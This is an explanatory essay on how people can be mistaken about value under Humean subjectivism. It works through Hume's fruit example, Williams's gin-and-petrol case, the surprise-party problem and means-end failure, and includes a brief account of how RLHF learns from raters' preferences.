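# Factual and instrumental error under Humean subjectivism about value

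## What a mistake about value could be if value depends on desire

Humean subjectivism, named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), is the view that what is valuable for a person, or what a person has reason to do, depends only on that person's desires. On this view, a walk or a career is good for someone because they want it or something it leads to, and no further fact makes that desire correct. Yet people take back judgments about what they had reason to do, and they regret some of their choices as mistakes. If value depends only on desire, it is not obvious what they could have got wrong.

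If value depends on desire, people can still be mistaken about it, partly because desiring something is different from thinking that one has a reason to pursue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) gives a standard modern statement of the view: a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some desire of hers, and that desire is the source of the reason. In the entry's opening example, Max and Caroline are deciding whether to eat at a restaurant that serves enormous onion rings. If Caroline's only relevant desire is for onion rings, she has no reason to go once the kitchen has stopped making them, even if she is sure she has one. If the kitchen does make them but she has never heard of it, she has a reason she doesn't know about. These mistakes are about what the restaurant serves, but she can also be wrong about what she wants, since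 she may mistake a wish for company for hunger.

Some versions of subjectivism base value on the desires a person has now. Others base it on what she would want under better conditions, for instance if she had no relevant false beliefs. Both allow judgments about value to be mistaken, but they differ on where the mistake lies.

Scholars dispute whether Hume himself held the view. Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, describes the idea that acting rationally is satisfying one's desires, whatever they are, as efficiently as possible. She traces it to Book II of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, but reports that many Hume scholars deny it was his, because it would count some plainly irresponsible or unstable behaviour as rational. The text also gives reason for caution, since in the passage examined below Hume argues about what reason can condemn and offers no theory of where reasons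 for action come from. "Humean" refers to a family of later views that build on his argument.

Wiland (2015), in *Reasons for action*, distinguishes subjectivists, who tie a person's reasons to what the person wants, from internal reasons theorists, who tie them to what can motivate the person. The English philosopher Bernard Williams is the best-known internal reasons theorist. Harrison and Craig (1998), in *Internal and external reasons*, illustrate his position with justice. On his view, the fact that justice requires an act gives me a reason to do it only if I also happen to want to be just. Williams treated prudence the same way, so that I have a reason to care about the distant future as much as the near future only if I have that kind of psychology. Subjectivists and internal reasons theorists agree on most of what follows.

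### Two views that Humean subjectivism is not

The claim that value depends on desire is distinct from the claims that value judgments are neither true nor false and that they are all false, though people often confuse it with one of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* separates the three positions for moral judgments, and the same distinctions can be drawn for judgments about value and reasons in general.

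Non-cognitivism is the view that value judgments do not aim at truth. A. J. Ayer held in 1936 that someone who calls stealing money wrong states nothing true or false, and does something closer to exclaiming "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. Rudolf Carnap, writing in 1937, took "Killing is evil" to mean the same as "Do not kill", and concluded that there could be no moral knowledge and no moral error. Not all non-cognitivists are committed to that conclusion, since later ones, such as Simon Blackburn, have tried to show why we may still treat moral judgments as if they were true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* illustrates how non-cognitivism's starting point differs from subjectivism's by comparing saying that one dislikes a thing with hissing at it. The statement is false if the speaker in fact likes the thing, whereas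 a hiss may be insincere but cannot be false. Under Humean subjectivism, value judgments resemble the statement in that they can be true or false, but they need not be about the speaker. Max can truly say that Caroline has a reason to go to the restaurant when he has none.

Error theory is the view that value judgments are attempts to state truths and that they always fail. The usual comparison is with an atheist's view of religious claims. "God loves you" purports to describe something, but the atheist thinks there is nothing for it to describe. Similarly, an error theorist about reasons would say that Caroline is wrong to think she has a reason to go to the restaurant, and that she would be just as wrong if it did serve onion rings. Humean subjectivists want to distinguish the person who misread the menu from the person who read it correctly, and error theory doesn't do this because it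 counts both as mistaken.

Humean subjectivism belongs to a third group of views, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls non-objectivism. On these views, there are facts about value, but they depend on us. In the entry's example, a diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but whether it is worth $1,000 depends on what people take it to be worth. A person can still know the price, and so can also get it wrong.

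The comparison with prices has limits. One buyer can be wrong about the price because everybody else fixes it, but under Humean subjectivism nobody else fixes what is good for Caroline. The slogan that the entry takes from *Hamlet*, that thinking makes things good or bad, does not quite fit either, because if Caroline's thinking made them so, she could never be wrong about them. She can be wrong only if there is a gap between what she wants and what she believes about it and about the world.

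### Final and instrumental desires

Desires differ in how they depend on beliefs, and therefore in how far they can be corrected. A final desire is a desire for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is for something as a means to something else one desires.

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume illustrates the difference between wanting something as a means and wanting it for its own sake. He imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. He might also say that he wants health because he needs it to work, that work brings money, and that money is a means to pleasure. Hume thinks it is absurd to ask for a reason beyond that. He argues that the chain of reasons cannot go on forever, so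 something must be desirable on its own account.

The links in such a chain are beliefs about causes. If the man learns that his exercises damage his joints and do nothing for his health, he loses his reason for wanting to do them. His hatred of pain doesn't rest on a belief about causes, so no discovery about causes can undermine it in this way. A single desire can also belong to more than one chain, as the two answers about health show. If the man retires, he no longer needs health for his work, but he still wants it because sickness hurts. Showing someone that a belief behind his desire is false therefore does not always show that he should give up the desire.

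Besides the desire itself, one might criticise the judgment about what one has reason to do, or the choice. Philosophers mark part of this difference by distinguishing normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, for which a person in fact acts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*). A judgment about what one has reason to do concerns normative reasons, while an explanation of a choice cites motivating ones. A person's motivating reasons can easily differ from the normative ones. The man may judge correctly that he has a reason to exercise, but still stay in bed. Or he may exercise because of a false theory about the blood, and so do what he has reason to do on mistaken grounds.

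### Hume's argument in the *Treatise*

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Book 2 of the *Treatise*, Hume argues against the old idea that reason and passion fight for control of conduct. "Passion" is his broad word for desires and emotions. He first argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reasoning either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects, and neither matters to us unless we already care about something it leads to. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. From this Hume infers that reason cannot resist a passion either, since only a contrary impulse could do that and reason supplies none. His second argument, in paragraphs 5 to 7 in modern editions, bears directly on error.

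Hume first claims that a passion is an "original existence", not a copy of anything else. My anger does not refer to anything beyond itself, any more than my being thirsty or over five feet tall does. Something is contrary to truth only if it is an idea that disagrees with the thing it represents. Passions represent nothing, so they cannot be false.

Hume's claim that passions represent nothing is hard to accept as he states it, because anger is usually anger at somebody and a desire is always a desire for something. Mattey's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a commentary named after Hume's section, finds a further difficulty in Hume's own theory of mind: ideas strictly copy impressions, not objects, and sense impressions are original existences just as much as passions are. Hume's conclusion that passions cannot be contrary to reason can survive on a weaker premise. A farmer's desire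 for rain has an object, but a drought leaves the desire unsatisfied, not false. A critic can reply that wanting a thing is partly seeing it as good, so a desire could misrepresent its object after all. The Humean has to answer that any such evaluation is a judgment that accompanies the desire and is not part of it. Much of the later dispute is about whether that answer is believable.

In the second step Hume asks why we call passions unreasonable at all, if they cannot be false. His answer is that a passion often comes with a judgment, and the judgment can be false. This happens in two ways only:

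- The passion rests on the supposition that something exists which does not. Mattey's example is the fear of a ghost.
- In acting on the passion, we choose means that are insufficient for the end, because we have misjudged causes and effects.

The first sense covers factual error, a mistaken judgment or choice that comes from a false belief about how things are. The second covers misjudged means, a false belief about what will bring about a desired end. Hume holds that when neither is present, the understanding can neither justify nor condemn the passion.

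In the third step, Hume partly withdraws the concession he made in the second. Even when a passion comes with a false judgment, it is the judgment, properly speaking, that is unreasonable. Someone who trembles at a ghost has both a belief and a fear, but only the belief is false. *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, which opens the third book of the *Treatise*, extends the point to actions, which are also neither true nor false. Hume says there that calling an action unreasonable because of the belief behind it is a figurative and improper way of speaking. Strictly, then, only the judgment is in error, and a desire or choice is mistaken only in the derivative sense that it depends on a mistaken judgment.

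### The fruit

Hume supports this division by describing what happens when we discover a mistake. I may want a fruit because I think it tastes excellent, but once you convince me that it does not, my longing ceases. Similarly, I will certain actions only because I suppose that they will bring about something I desire. My willing of them is "only secondary", and I become indifferent to them when I find that they will not work. In both cases, the desire ends because I lose the belief it depended on, not because reason overpowers it. My desire for something that tastes good is as strong as before.

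Hume returns to the fruit in the third book to illustrate both errors. I make one error when I see a disagreeable fruit from a distance and think it delicious, and a second when I choose the wrong means of reaching it, "nor is there any third one" that could enter into our reasoning about actions. The example also shows why the second book's account of the first error, as a belief in objects that do not exist, was too narrow. The fruit does exist, but I am wrong about its taste. The third book defines the error more broadly, as supposing that a pleasure or pain lies in an object that has no tendency to produce it. A Humean subjectivist today would widen it again, to any false belief on which a desire rests.

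Hume's psychological claim that passions yield "without any opposition" as soon as we see our mistake does not always hold. Many people know that a house spider is harmless and still fear it. If someone fears the spider because she believes it is venomous, her fear rests on a false supposition, so it is unreasonable in Hume's first sense. If she learns the truth but stays afraid, her fear no longer rests on that supposition, and by Hume's list there is oddly nothing left to correct. She may well want to be rid of the fear, and that gives her a reason to work on it, but it does not make the fear mistaken.

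### What the list leaves out

Hume's list leaves out some familiar kinds of irrationality, including inconsistent preferences and failing to take what one knows to be the means to one's ends. A person whose preferences cannot all be satisfied or ranked together need not believe anything false about objects or causes, so nothing Hume says in these paragraphs counts against her. Whether later Humeans may demand consistency is a separate question.

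Hume says expressly that it is not contrary to reason to prefer my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater, alongside his notorious remark about preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A trivial good can produce the stronger desire because of its circumstances, just as a well-placed one-pound weight can lift a hundred pounds. A student who watches another episode the night before an exam, even though she would say the exam matters more to her, has no fact wrong. Hume thinks strength of mind is the victory of calm passions over violent ones. Calm passions are easy to confuse with reason because we hardly feel them, so people say the student is ignoring her reason when she is giving in to the more violent of two desires.

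The phrase "lesser good" is awkward for a subjectivist. If desire settles what is good for the student, it is unclear why the thing she wants less would be the greater good. Hume seems to measure good by enjoyment here. A subjectivist could say instead that the exam serves more of her desires, or more lasting ones, and that a strong momentary desire can still outweigh them when she chooses.

This account also separates error from blame. Errors of fact are commonly innocent, and Hume thinks that a person who makes one deserves pity more than blame. In the later *Enquiry* appendix, he compares Oedipus, who killed Laius without knowing that the man was his father, with Nero, who knew every relevant fact when he had his mother Agrippina killed. A Humean can therefore condemn Nero without reservation, but cannot say that he was misinformed. We detest Nero because we feel sentiments against which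 he had hardened himself, not because we have noticed some relation that he overlooked.

### Preferences as training data

The puzzle is now also a practical one, because developers of AI systems use people's preferences to define what counts as a good output. They use expressed preferences, which are recorded choices, ratings or statements that they take as evidence of what someone wants. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages in its basic form.

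First, a language model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a human rater marks which one is better. Developers collect many of these comparisons. Second, they train another model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, and in the usual formula the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead means about 88 per cent. Third, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it behaved before. The reward model can score millions of answers that no rater sees. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, and developers commonly add other training, such as rewards for answers that a program can check.

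In the basic method, the comparisons are the only evidence of which answers are better. A rater may pick an answer because she believes a false sentence in it, much as Hume's man reaches for the fruit because he is wrong about its taste. If she saw the mistake, she might well choose the other answer. But the training data contain only her choice, not the belief behind it, so the reward model learns to predict that choice like any other.

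## False belief and the gin-and-petrol case

When a rater picks an answer because she believes a false sentence in it, her choice is easy to explain, but it is harder to say whether she had a reason to make it. Hume's argument leaves that question open. Bernard Williams took up such questions in his 1979 essay *Internal and External Reasons*, the source of much of the later debate. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, reports that Williams wrote it for a series of meetings on rationality in the 1970s and framed it as a response to a paper by Martin Hollis on how desire relates to reason.

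### The sub-Humean model

Williams distinguishes two ways of understanding a sentence such as "Ann has a reason to leave". On the internal interpretation, it is true only if leaving would serve one of her motives. On the external interpretation, it can be true whatever her motives are. He discusses error while working out what the internal interpretation requires, before he argues that all external claims are false.

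He starts from the simplest theory available, which he calls the sub-Humean model because people sometimes credit Hume with it although Hume's own views were more complex. He words it in two ways:

- A person has a reason to do something if and only if she has some desire that doing it will serve.
- A person has a reason to do something if and only if she has some desire that she believes doing it will serve.

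The two wordings agree as long as the agent's beliefs are true. If Ann wants to catch the last train and knows that it leaves at eleven, both imply that she has a reason to set off at half past ten. If the train left at ten but she still thinks it leaves at eleven, only the second wording implies that she has this reason.

Williams first widens the model from desires to the agent's motivational set, S, which includes desires as well as dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and projects. His proposition (i) is that an internal reason statement is false if the agent's S lacks an appropriate element. If nothing in Max's S bears on onion rings or on Caroline's company, he has no internal reason to go to the restaurant with her.

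On the sub-Humean model, every element of S also gives rise to a reason. Williams denies this, excluding desires that rest on false belief. He does not exclude desires for being regrettable, imprudent or deviant, since he thinks those raise different issues.

### Petrol in the bottle

A man wants a gin and tonic. He believes the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Does he have a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it?

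Williams finds it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink the petrol, and natural to say that he has no reason to, although he thinks he does. But Williams also sees a case for saying that the man has a reason. If he drinks it, we can explain his action by what he wanted and believed, which is how we explain anything people do for a reason. We would need another kind of explanation if he had drunk it while sleepwalking, but exactly the same kind if the bottle had held gin. Williams thinks this matters a good deal because, if there are reasons for action, people must sometimes act for them, and those reasons must then figure in some correct explanation of what they do.

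One could therefore stipulate that the man has a reason to drink the petrol, and accept the oddness. This means adopting the second wording of the model. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, points out that a leading theory of the time already had this consequence. Donald Davidson had argued in 1963 that the reasons that justify an action are the desires and beliefs that explain it in a certain way. The man's desire for gin and his belief about the bottle explain his drinking, so by that theory he had a reason. Finlay reads the petrol example as a problem that Williams is raising for the theory.

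Williams rejects this stipulation. He argues that it would make internal reasons a device for explaining behaviour, without regard to whether the agent is rational, and that philosophers would then look for another sort of reason that did concern rationality. He thinks there is no need to, because what an observer can truly say about a man's internal reasons is also what the man could conclude for himself by deliberating. The petrol drinker, for example, asks himself whether to drink this and decides that he should because it is gin. If someone then tells him that it is petrol, he will think that he never had a reason to drink it, rather than that he had one and has just lost it. Stipulating that he had a reason would endorse a judgment that he now retracts.

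So Williams adopts proposition (ii). An element of S gives a person no reason to do something if the element exists only because of a false belief, or if the person falsely believes that doing it would help satisfy the element.

Both clauses apply to the petrol drinker, depending on which of his desires one considers. His desire for gin does not depend on a false belief, since he would want gin whatever was in the bottle, but he falsely believes that drinking this will get him some. He also wants to drink what is in this bottle, and drinking it would satisfy that desire. He would therefore have a reason to drink petrol even on the first wording of the sub-Humean model. To avoid this result, Williams needs the clause about desires that exist only because of a false belief. The same is true of Hume's fruit example, in which the man wants both that particular fruit and something that tastes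 good.

A factual error and a misjudgment of means can be the same mistake. If we start from the man's desire for the contents of the bottle, his mistake is about what they are, but if we start from his desire for gin, it is about how to get it. Williams's verdict is the same either way.

Williams denies that the man has a reason to drink, but he accepts part of the opposing intuition. If the man does drink, he is, "relative to his false belief, acting rationally". His choice is mistaken, but he has not reasoned badly in making it.

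According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Williams, his official thesis gives only a necessary condition for having a reason. The man in the petrol case doesn't meet that condition, so Williams can say firmly that the man has no reason to drink. Saying that someone does have a reason because she has a suitable desire and no false beliefs requires the stronger claim that the condition is also sufficient. The entry finds signs that Williams accepted this, including his remark in a 1985 book that wanting to do something is of course a reason for doing it. Subjectivists accept the stronger claim openly.

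### Reasons one wrongly believes in and reasons one does not know of

According to Williams's proposition (iii), a person may believe a false internal reason statement about himself or fail to know a true one. Caroline could make either mistake about the restaurant. Both are possible because whether an act serves a person's desires depends on the facts, not just on his beliefs about them.

The petrol drinker wrongly thinks that he has a reason to drink. He also has a reason not to drink, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out, because he would want to leave the petrol alone if he realised what it was. Presumably his S already included a desire to avoid being ill. An internal theory can therefore count him as seriously mistaken without appealing to any value that he doesn't already hold.

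A person may have a reason without knowing it because he doesn't know some fact. Suppose that the man's sister has left a bottle of real gin in his kitchen cupboard. He has a reason to open the cupboard, though he doesn't know it. But Williams thinks the unknown fact's relevance to the person's actions has to be "fairly close and immediate". Otherwise we say only that he would have a reason if he knew. Williams doesn't work out exactly when a fact is relevant enough, but he suggests that this must have to do with when the person's ignorance helps explain what he actually does.

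This suggestion fits the cupboard case. If the man walks to the shop, he does so partly because he doesn't know about his sister's bottle. Now suppose that a stranger three streets away has decided to give a case of gin to the first person who rings her doorbell after nine. It would be strange to say that the man has a reason to ring her doorbell, and if we wanted to explain how he spent the evening, we would not mention that he hadn't heard of her plan. His ignorance does explain why he stayed at home in the sense that he would have gone if he had known, but in that sense ignorance of countless facts explains everything anyone does, including failing to pick the winning lottery numbers. Williams's test relies on our sense of which explanations are worth giving. Because this is a matter of degree, the line between having a reason and being such that one would have a reason is blurred.

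A person may also be unaware of something in his own S. According to Williams, an unrecognised desire gives a person a reason to do something only if doing it could answer a question that he might deliberate about and that arises partly from the desire. Someone who mistakes her loneliness for hunger has a reason to ring a friend, because ringing a friend is a sensible answer to the question of what to do about being lonely. If someone scrubs her hands repeatedly because of guilt she doesn't recognise, her wish to be free of the guilt explains the scrubbing but gives her no reason to scrub, because the two are connected only symbolically.

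### Justified mistakes and missing information

The petrol drinker might be careless, or he might have good evidence for his belief. Suppose that a reliable barman poured the drink from a sealed bottle with a gin label, and that the petrol has no smell. Proposition (ii) still applies to him. His evidence makes his belief reasonable and clears him of blame, but the belief is false, so he has no reason to drink, and we would still stop him from drinking.

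Now suppose that the liquid stinks of petrol and he ignores the smell because he is looking forward to his drink. Williams's phrase still fits him, since he acts rationally relative to his false belief, but that assessment seems too lenient. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, gives a stricter account, on which rationality consists in making good use of the information one has or could reasonably be expected to get. By that standard, the man who ignores the smell is irrational, unlike the man with the sealed bottle. Both have made the same mistake about their reasons. They differ in how they formed their beliefs, which is a matter for a theory of belief rather than a theory of value.

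Missing information is easily confused with false belief, but they are different. A man who has never thought about his cupboard has no false belief about it. He misses a chance, but he has made no judgment that anyone could correct. He makes an error only when he draws a conclusion, such as that there is no gin in the house or that he has no reason to look. In practice people constantly draw such conclusions, because we rarely notice a gap in our knowledge without filling it with an assumption. When he walks to the shop, he almost certainly believes he has run out.

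Error and ignorance also call for different remedies. Correcting an error means removing a belief, and it is often fairly clear which one, while curing ignorance means adding facts, with no obvious point at which to stop. Corrected desire, meaning what a person would still want without the relevant false beliefs, deals only with error. This can be an advantage. A lost tourist who knows that she is lost has a reason to buy a map, though she has no false beliefs about where she is. She would still have that reason if we removed every error from her mind, but she would have no use for the map if we gave her all the relevant facts.

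Williams mentions a failure of imagination that falls between error and ignorance. A person may want some change only because he hasn't sufficiently imagined what it would be like, and lose the desire once he imagines it more concretely. A couple who dream of running a lighthouse, for example, may know the facts about the isolation and the weather and have no false beliefs about either. Proposition (ii) as stated does not apply to them, because their desire comes from insufficient imagination and not from a false belief. But Williams counts imagination as part of deliberation, so he can still say that they may be wrong about what they have reason to do.

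### Desires that outlive the belief behind them

A woman starts learning Welsh because she believes her grandmother came from Wales. Two years later, she finds out her grandmother came from Cornwall. By then she loves the language and wants to go on. Does her desire give her a reason to continue?

Under proposition (ii), the answer depends on whether the existence of the desire "is dependent" on false belief. If any false belief in a desire's history disqualifies it, then she has no reason to continue, and most of us have no reason to pursue many of the things we care about, since people choose careers, towns and spouses under misapprehensions. The phrase more plausibly refers to what sustains the desire now. A false belief led the woman to want to learn Welsh, but she has given up that belief and still wants to learn, so her desire no longer depends on it. Williams does not discuss such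 a case, but this reading suits his general picture. He holds that an agent can discover his reasons by deliberating, and the woman can deliberate with all the facts in view and still decide to continue.

On this account, whether she has a reason to learn Welsh changes over time. When she signed up, she was interested in Welsh only because she believed it was her grandmother's language, so she had no reason of the kind she thought she had. A friend who knew the truth could have told her so. Now she does have a reason, and the same friend would be wrong to tell her that learning Welsh is a mistake. In between, there must have been a period when she still believed the story about her grandmother but would have carried on without it. Her belief was still false then, but the desire that had once rested on it already gave her a reason to continue.

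The principle also applies to less attractive desires. Suppose the man in Williams's example hears that the bottle contains petrol, believes it, and still wants to drink it. His desire no longer rests on a false belief, so proposition (ii) gives us no ground for dismissing it. If he also wants to go on living, as nearly everyone does, he has a much stronger reason to put the bottle down, and drinking would be a bad choice given his own desires. But the craving itself isn't an error, any more than the fear of a spider that one knows to be harmless.

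### The surprise party

Mark Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), a defence of a Humean theory of reasons, describes a case in which learning a fact destroys the reason the fact provides. Nate loves successful surprise parties and hates all other parties. His friends are hiding in his living room. Schroeder thinks the party is a reason for Nate to go in, because he will love it if he does. But Nate cannot go in for that reason, because once he learns about the party it can't surprise him, and he will want to stay away.

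The case is a problem for the idea that we can find out what is good for a person by correcting his false beliefs and seeing what he then wants. Nate falsely believes that the living room is empty. If we correct him, he stops wanting to go in, though he would have had a wonderful evening if we had said nothing.

Sobel has a similar example. There might be a peculiar taste that people are glad to have tried once and never want to try again. Those who have tried it would recommend it to those who haven't, but thinking about the taste would never move anybody to try it, whether or not they had tried it before. Sobel calls a reason "fragile" if a person has it and would lose it on becoming ideally informed. He calls it "superfragile" if a person cannot have the reason and be moved by it at the same time, and he suggests that the taste may be an example. Nate's reason, if he has one, is a clearer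 example, because the knowledge that would move him would also spoil the party.

Sobel's solution is to treat the informed version of a person as an adviser. We should ask what an informed Nate would want the actual, ignorant Nate to do, rather than what Nate would want to do if he knew everything. The informed Nate would want him to walk into the living room. Sobel takes this approach from Peter Railton, who proposed it for a person's good, and from Michael Smith, who proposed something like it for reasons. It still bases the answer on Nate's desires, but the informed desire is now about what the actual Nate does.

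Nate may well go into the living room for a reason if a friend he trusts tells him, "Go into the living room. I can't tell you why, but you'll be glad you did." Williams allows that people sometimes act because they believe, on someone's authority, that there is some reason or other for doing a thing, but he regards these cases as secondary. In Nate's case, the friend's assurance explains why he goes in, while the party explains only why she gave it. Because Nate knows that it is his birthday, her assurance might also lead him to guess that there is a party, which would spoil the surprise.

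### Whether the petrol drinker has a reason in another sense

One objection to Williams disputes his first premise, that it is odd to say that the man has a reason to drink. Plenty of people would find it natural to say that he had a perfectly good reason but was unlucky. Schroeder therefore distinguishes objective reasons, which depend on the facts, from subjective reasons, which depend on what the person believes. Roughly, someone has a subjective reason to act if she believes something that would be an objective reason if it were true. The petrol drinker has only a subjective reason. Derek Parfit makes much the same distinction in *On What Matters* (2011). He says that a person has an apparent reason when her beliefs would, if true, give her a reason, and he ties the rationality of what we do to our apparent reasons. Parfit rejected desire-based theories altogether, so the distinction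 is used by both supporters and opponents of those theories.

Williams can accept most of this. His notion of acting rationally relative to a false belief is close to Schroeder's notion of acting on a subjective reason. If the only question were which of the two to call a "reason", they would have little to disagree about.

If subjective reasons were the only reasons, nobody who acted on a false belief could be wrong about what she had reason to do. The man would be right that he has a reason to drink, even though his belief about the bottle is false, and we would have to give up half of Williams's proposition (iii). We also couldn't make sense of his asking for advice. When he holds up the glass and asks whether he should drink it, he wants to know about the liquid. A bystander who answered that he should, given what he believes, would mislead him.

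The subjective sense is useful when we are assessing the man rather than advising him. Suppose instead that the bottle holds gin and he thinks it holds petrol. He wants a gin and tonic, but he pours the gin down the sink. He had a reason to drink it and no reason to waste it, yet nobody would think that he had acted foolishly. He would have been foolish to drink it, even though he would have enjoyed it. A Humean subjectivist needs both standards and must keep them separate, using the facts to judge whether a choice was mistaken and what the person believed, or should have believed, to judge whether it was sensible.

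### Must a reason be able to explain an action?

The more damaging criticisms concern Williams's claim that a reason must be able to explain what someone does. He uses this claim mainly against external reasons, but it also determines what he can say about Nate. Finlay sets out the argument that most commentators have found in the essay. Its first premise is that a fact is a reason for someone to act only if believing it could move her to act. The second is that the belief could move her only if something in her motivational set enabled it to. External reasons by definition have no such support, so there are none.

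Critics of the second premise object that a belief might move someone without help from any desire she already had. Williams has a fairly good reply. He lets S include dispositions of many kinds, so if a belief would move someone, she was already disposed to respond to it, and that disposition was part of her S. But this makes the second premise almost trivial, so the whole argument depends on the first.

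Sobel argues that this appeal to explanation fails because its first premise is either too weak to support Williams's thesis about internal reasons or the same as that thesis, depending on what "could" means. If it means only that the person is able to do the act, the premise does not help identify which considerations are reasons. If it means that the consideration moves her to act in some possible situation, the premise is too permissive. Radical brain surgery could give a woman a passion for counting blades of grass, but we would not conclude that she has a reason to count them now. So Williams must mean that the consideration could move her after sound deliberation that starts from her actual motives, which is just his thesis about internal reasons.

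Finlay replies that Williams's essay rests instead on an analysis of what a reason is. To believe that a fact is a reason for you to act is to believe that it explains why you would act if you deliberated soundly. On this reading, Williams is repairing Davidson's theory. He keeps Davidson's idea that a reason is a kind of explanation, but deals with the petrol drinker by requiring an explanation of what the man would do without his false belief. Sobel's charge of repetition is much weaker against this reading, since a definition is supposed to say the same thing as what it defines. Finlay himself has doubts about whether the definition is right. He thinks that even if a reason is some kind of explanation, it may explain why acting would be good in some respect rather than why the agent would act.

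These two analyses give the same result for the petrol, because drinking it would not be good for the man and he would not drink it if he knew what it was. But they give different results for Nate, because the party explains why going into the living room would be good for him but not why he would go in after sound deliberation, since he would then stay out.

Sobel's second argument is that fragile reasons of this sort show that Williams's claim is false. Finlay replies that Williams would deny that these are reasons, because he requires the unknown fact to be close and immediate, and in such cases it is not. Nate's friends are only a few feet away, but Williams connected closeness with whether ignorance helps to explain what a person does, and by that test Nate differs from the man with gin in his cupboard. The man takes off his coat if we tell him about the gin, but Nate stays in the kitchen,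 as he was going to do anyway, even if we tell him about the party. His ignorance therefore does not explain why he stays there.

Williams has a principled ground for his verdict, but the verdict is still hard to accept. If Nate goes to bed early and hears about the party the next morning, he will surely think he had a reason to go into the living room. Sobel thinks we talk this way when we say we had a reason all along and no way of suspecting it. A defender of Williams could say that going in would have been good for Nate and served his desires, but that he had no reason to do it. This separates what is valuable for a person from what she has reason to do, which Humean subjectivists usually treat together. Sobel prefers to give up the link between reasons and explanation. He argues that the best version of subjectivism must do so, because what matters to a subjectivist is that a person's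 desires give her reasons, and Nate's desires do that whether or not he can act on them knowingly.

Queloz also answers the worry that the link with explanation makes people absurdly self-absorbed, as if they had to consult their own desires before they could act for a reason. Williams wrote in 2001 that when a consideration leads someone to act, it does so because it makes sense to him as a reason. It must make sense in terms of his S, but he need not think about his S. Queloz compares this with eyesight, since a person needs eyes to see but does not see his own eyes. The petrol drinker thinks "this is gin", not "I have a desire that this would satisfy", so when he finds out the truth, he takes himself to have been wrong about the bottle and not about himself.

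The table applies these standards to each case.

| Case | Desire | Judgment about reasons | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol taken for gin | The desire for gin is in order; the desire for this liquid rests on a false belief | "I have a reason to drink this" is false | Drinking is mistaken, though rational relative to the belief |
| The same, with excellent evidence | As above | False, but reasonable | Mistaken and blameless |
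| Gin in the cupboard, never thought about | In order | No error until he concludes that he has no reason to look | Not looking misses a reason; it is an error only if it rests on a false belief |
| Welsh, after the truth about the grandmother | In order, since it no longer rests on the false belief | "I have a reason to continue" is true | Signing up was mistaken; continuing is not |
| The surprise party | In order | "I have no reason to go in" is true for Williams and false for Schroeder | Staying out misses a good evening; whether it also misses a reason is in dispute |

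## Mistakes about means and failures to take them

The petrol drinker made a factual error about his means, and he would have put his glass down if he had known what was in it. A person shows means-end failure when they don't take the means they correctly believe necessary to an end they still have. Even someone who knows everything relevant can do this. A factual error and a means-end failure can lead to the same act, so an onlooker may not be able to tell which has occurred.

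### The bus and the train

Suppose a woman has a job interview across town. Arriving on time is worth 10 to her, on a scale of how much she wants things, and arriving late is worth nothing. The bus is free, and she believes it will get her there on time with probability 0.9. The train would succeed with probability 0.95, but the fare and the trouble together count for −3 on the same scale. By her beliefs, the bus is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the train 0.95 × 10 − 3 = 6.5, so she takes the bus. In fact roadworks have cut the bus's chance to 0.3, so its true value is 3, less than the train's 6.5.

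Taking the bus is a factual error, because she reasoned correctly from what she believed and would have chosen differently if she had been told about the roadworks. A smaller mistake about the odds might have done no harm. The bus is the better choice whenever its chance of success is above 0.65, so if the true figure had been 0.7, her estimate would have been wrong but her choice would have been right. As things are, she has chosen the worse option even on the three mornings in ten when the bus gets her there on time.

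Now suppose that she has read about the roadworks, puts the bus's chance at 0.3, does the sum correctly and gets on the bus anyway. More information wouldn't help her. She may not have made a mistake, because the numbers may not match what she wants. The bus is the better choice if she hates trains so much that the journey's disvalue to her is more than 6.5, or if arriving on time is worth less than about 4.6 to her, perhaps because she doesn't much want the job. But if the numbers are right, she has knowingly taken the option that serves her desires worse.

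The bus sometimes gets through, so the train is not strictly a necessary means. For a pure case of means-end failure, suppose the company has cancelled the bus. She knows this and still wants to be at the interview, but she keeps sitting at the bus stop.

A passion is unreasonable in Hume's second sense only if it involves a mistaken judgment about causes and effects, so this sense applies only to the woman who is wrong about the odds. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, knows of no passage in which Hume explicitly denies that neglecting the means to one's ends is contrary to reason. But he thinks the denial follows from Hume's claim that actions cannot be contrary to reason because they are neither true nor false. Most later Humeans have wanted to be able to criticise the woman at the bus stop, and the question is whether their view allows it.

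### Deliberation about more than causes

The calculation about the bus and the train makes deliberation look simpler than it usually is. Williams, following the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, denies that merely discovering that an act would cause an end is a piece of practical reasoning. Even someone with no wish to travel can learn that the train gets in at nine. Williams's clear example of practical reasoning is concluding that one has reason to do something because it would be the most convenient, economical or pleasant way to get what one wants. Other elements of the person's motivational set then help to decide the matter. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* reads Williams and Kolnai as holding that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. That seems a little strong for Williams, whose example is a choice among means.

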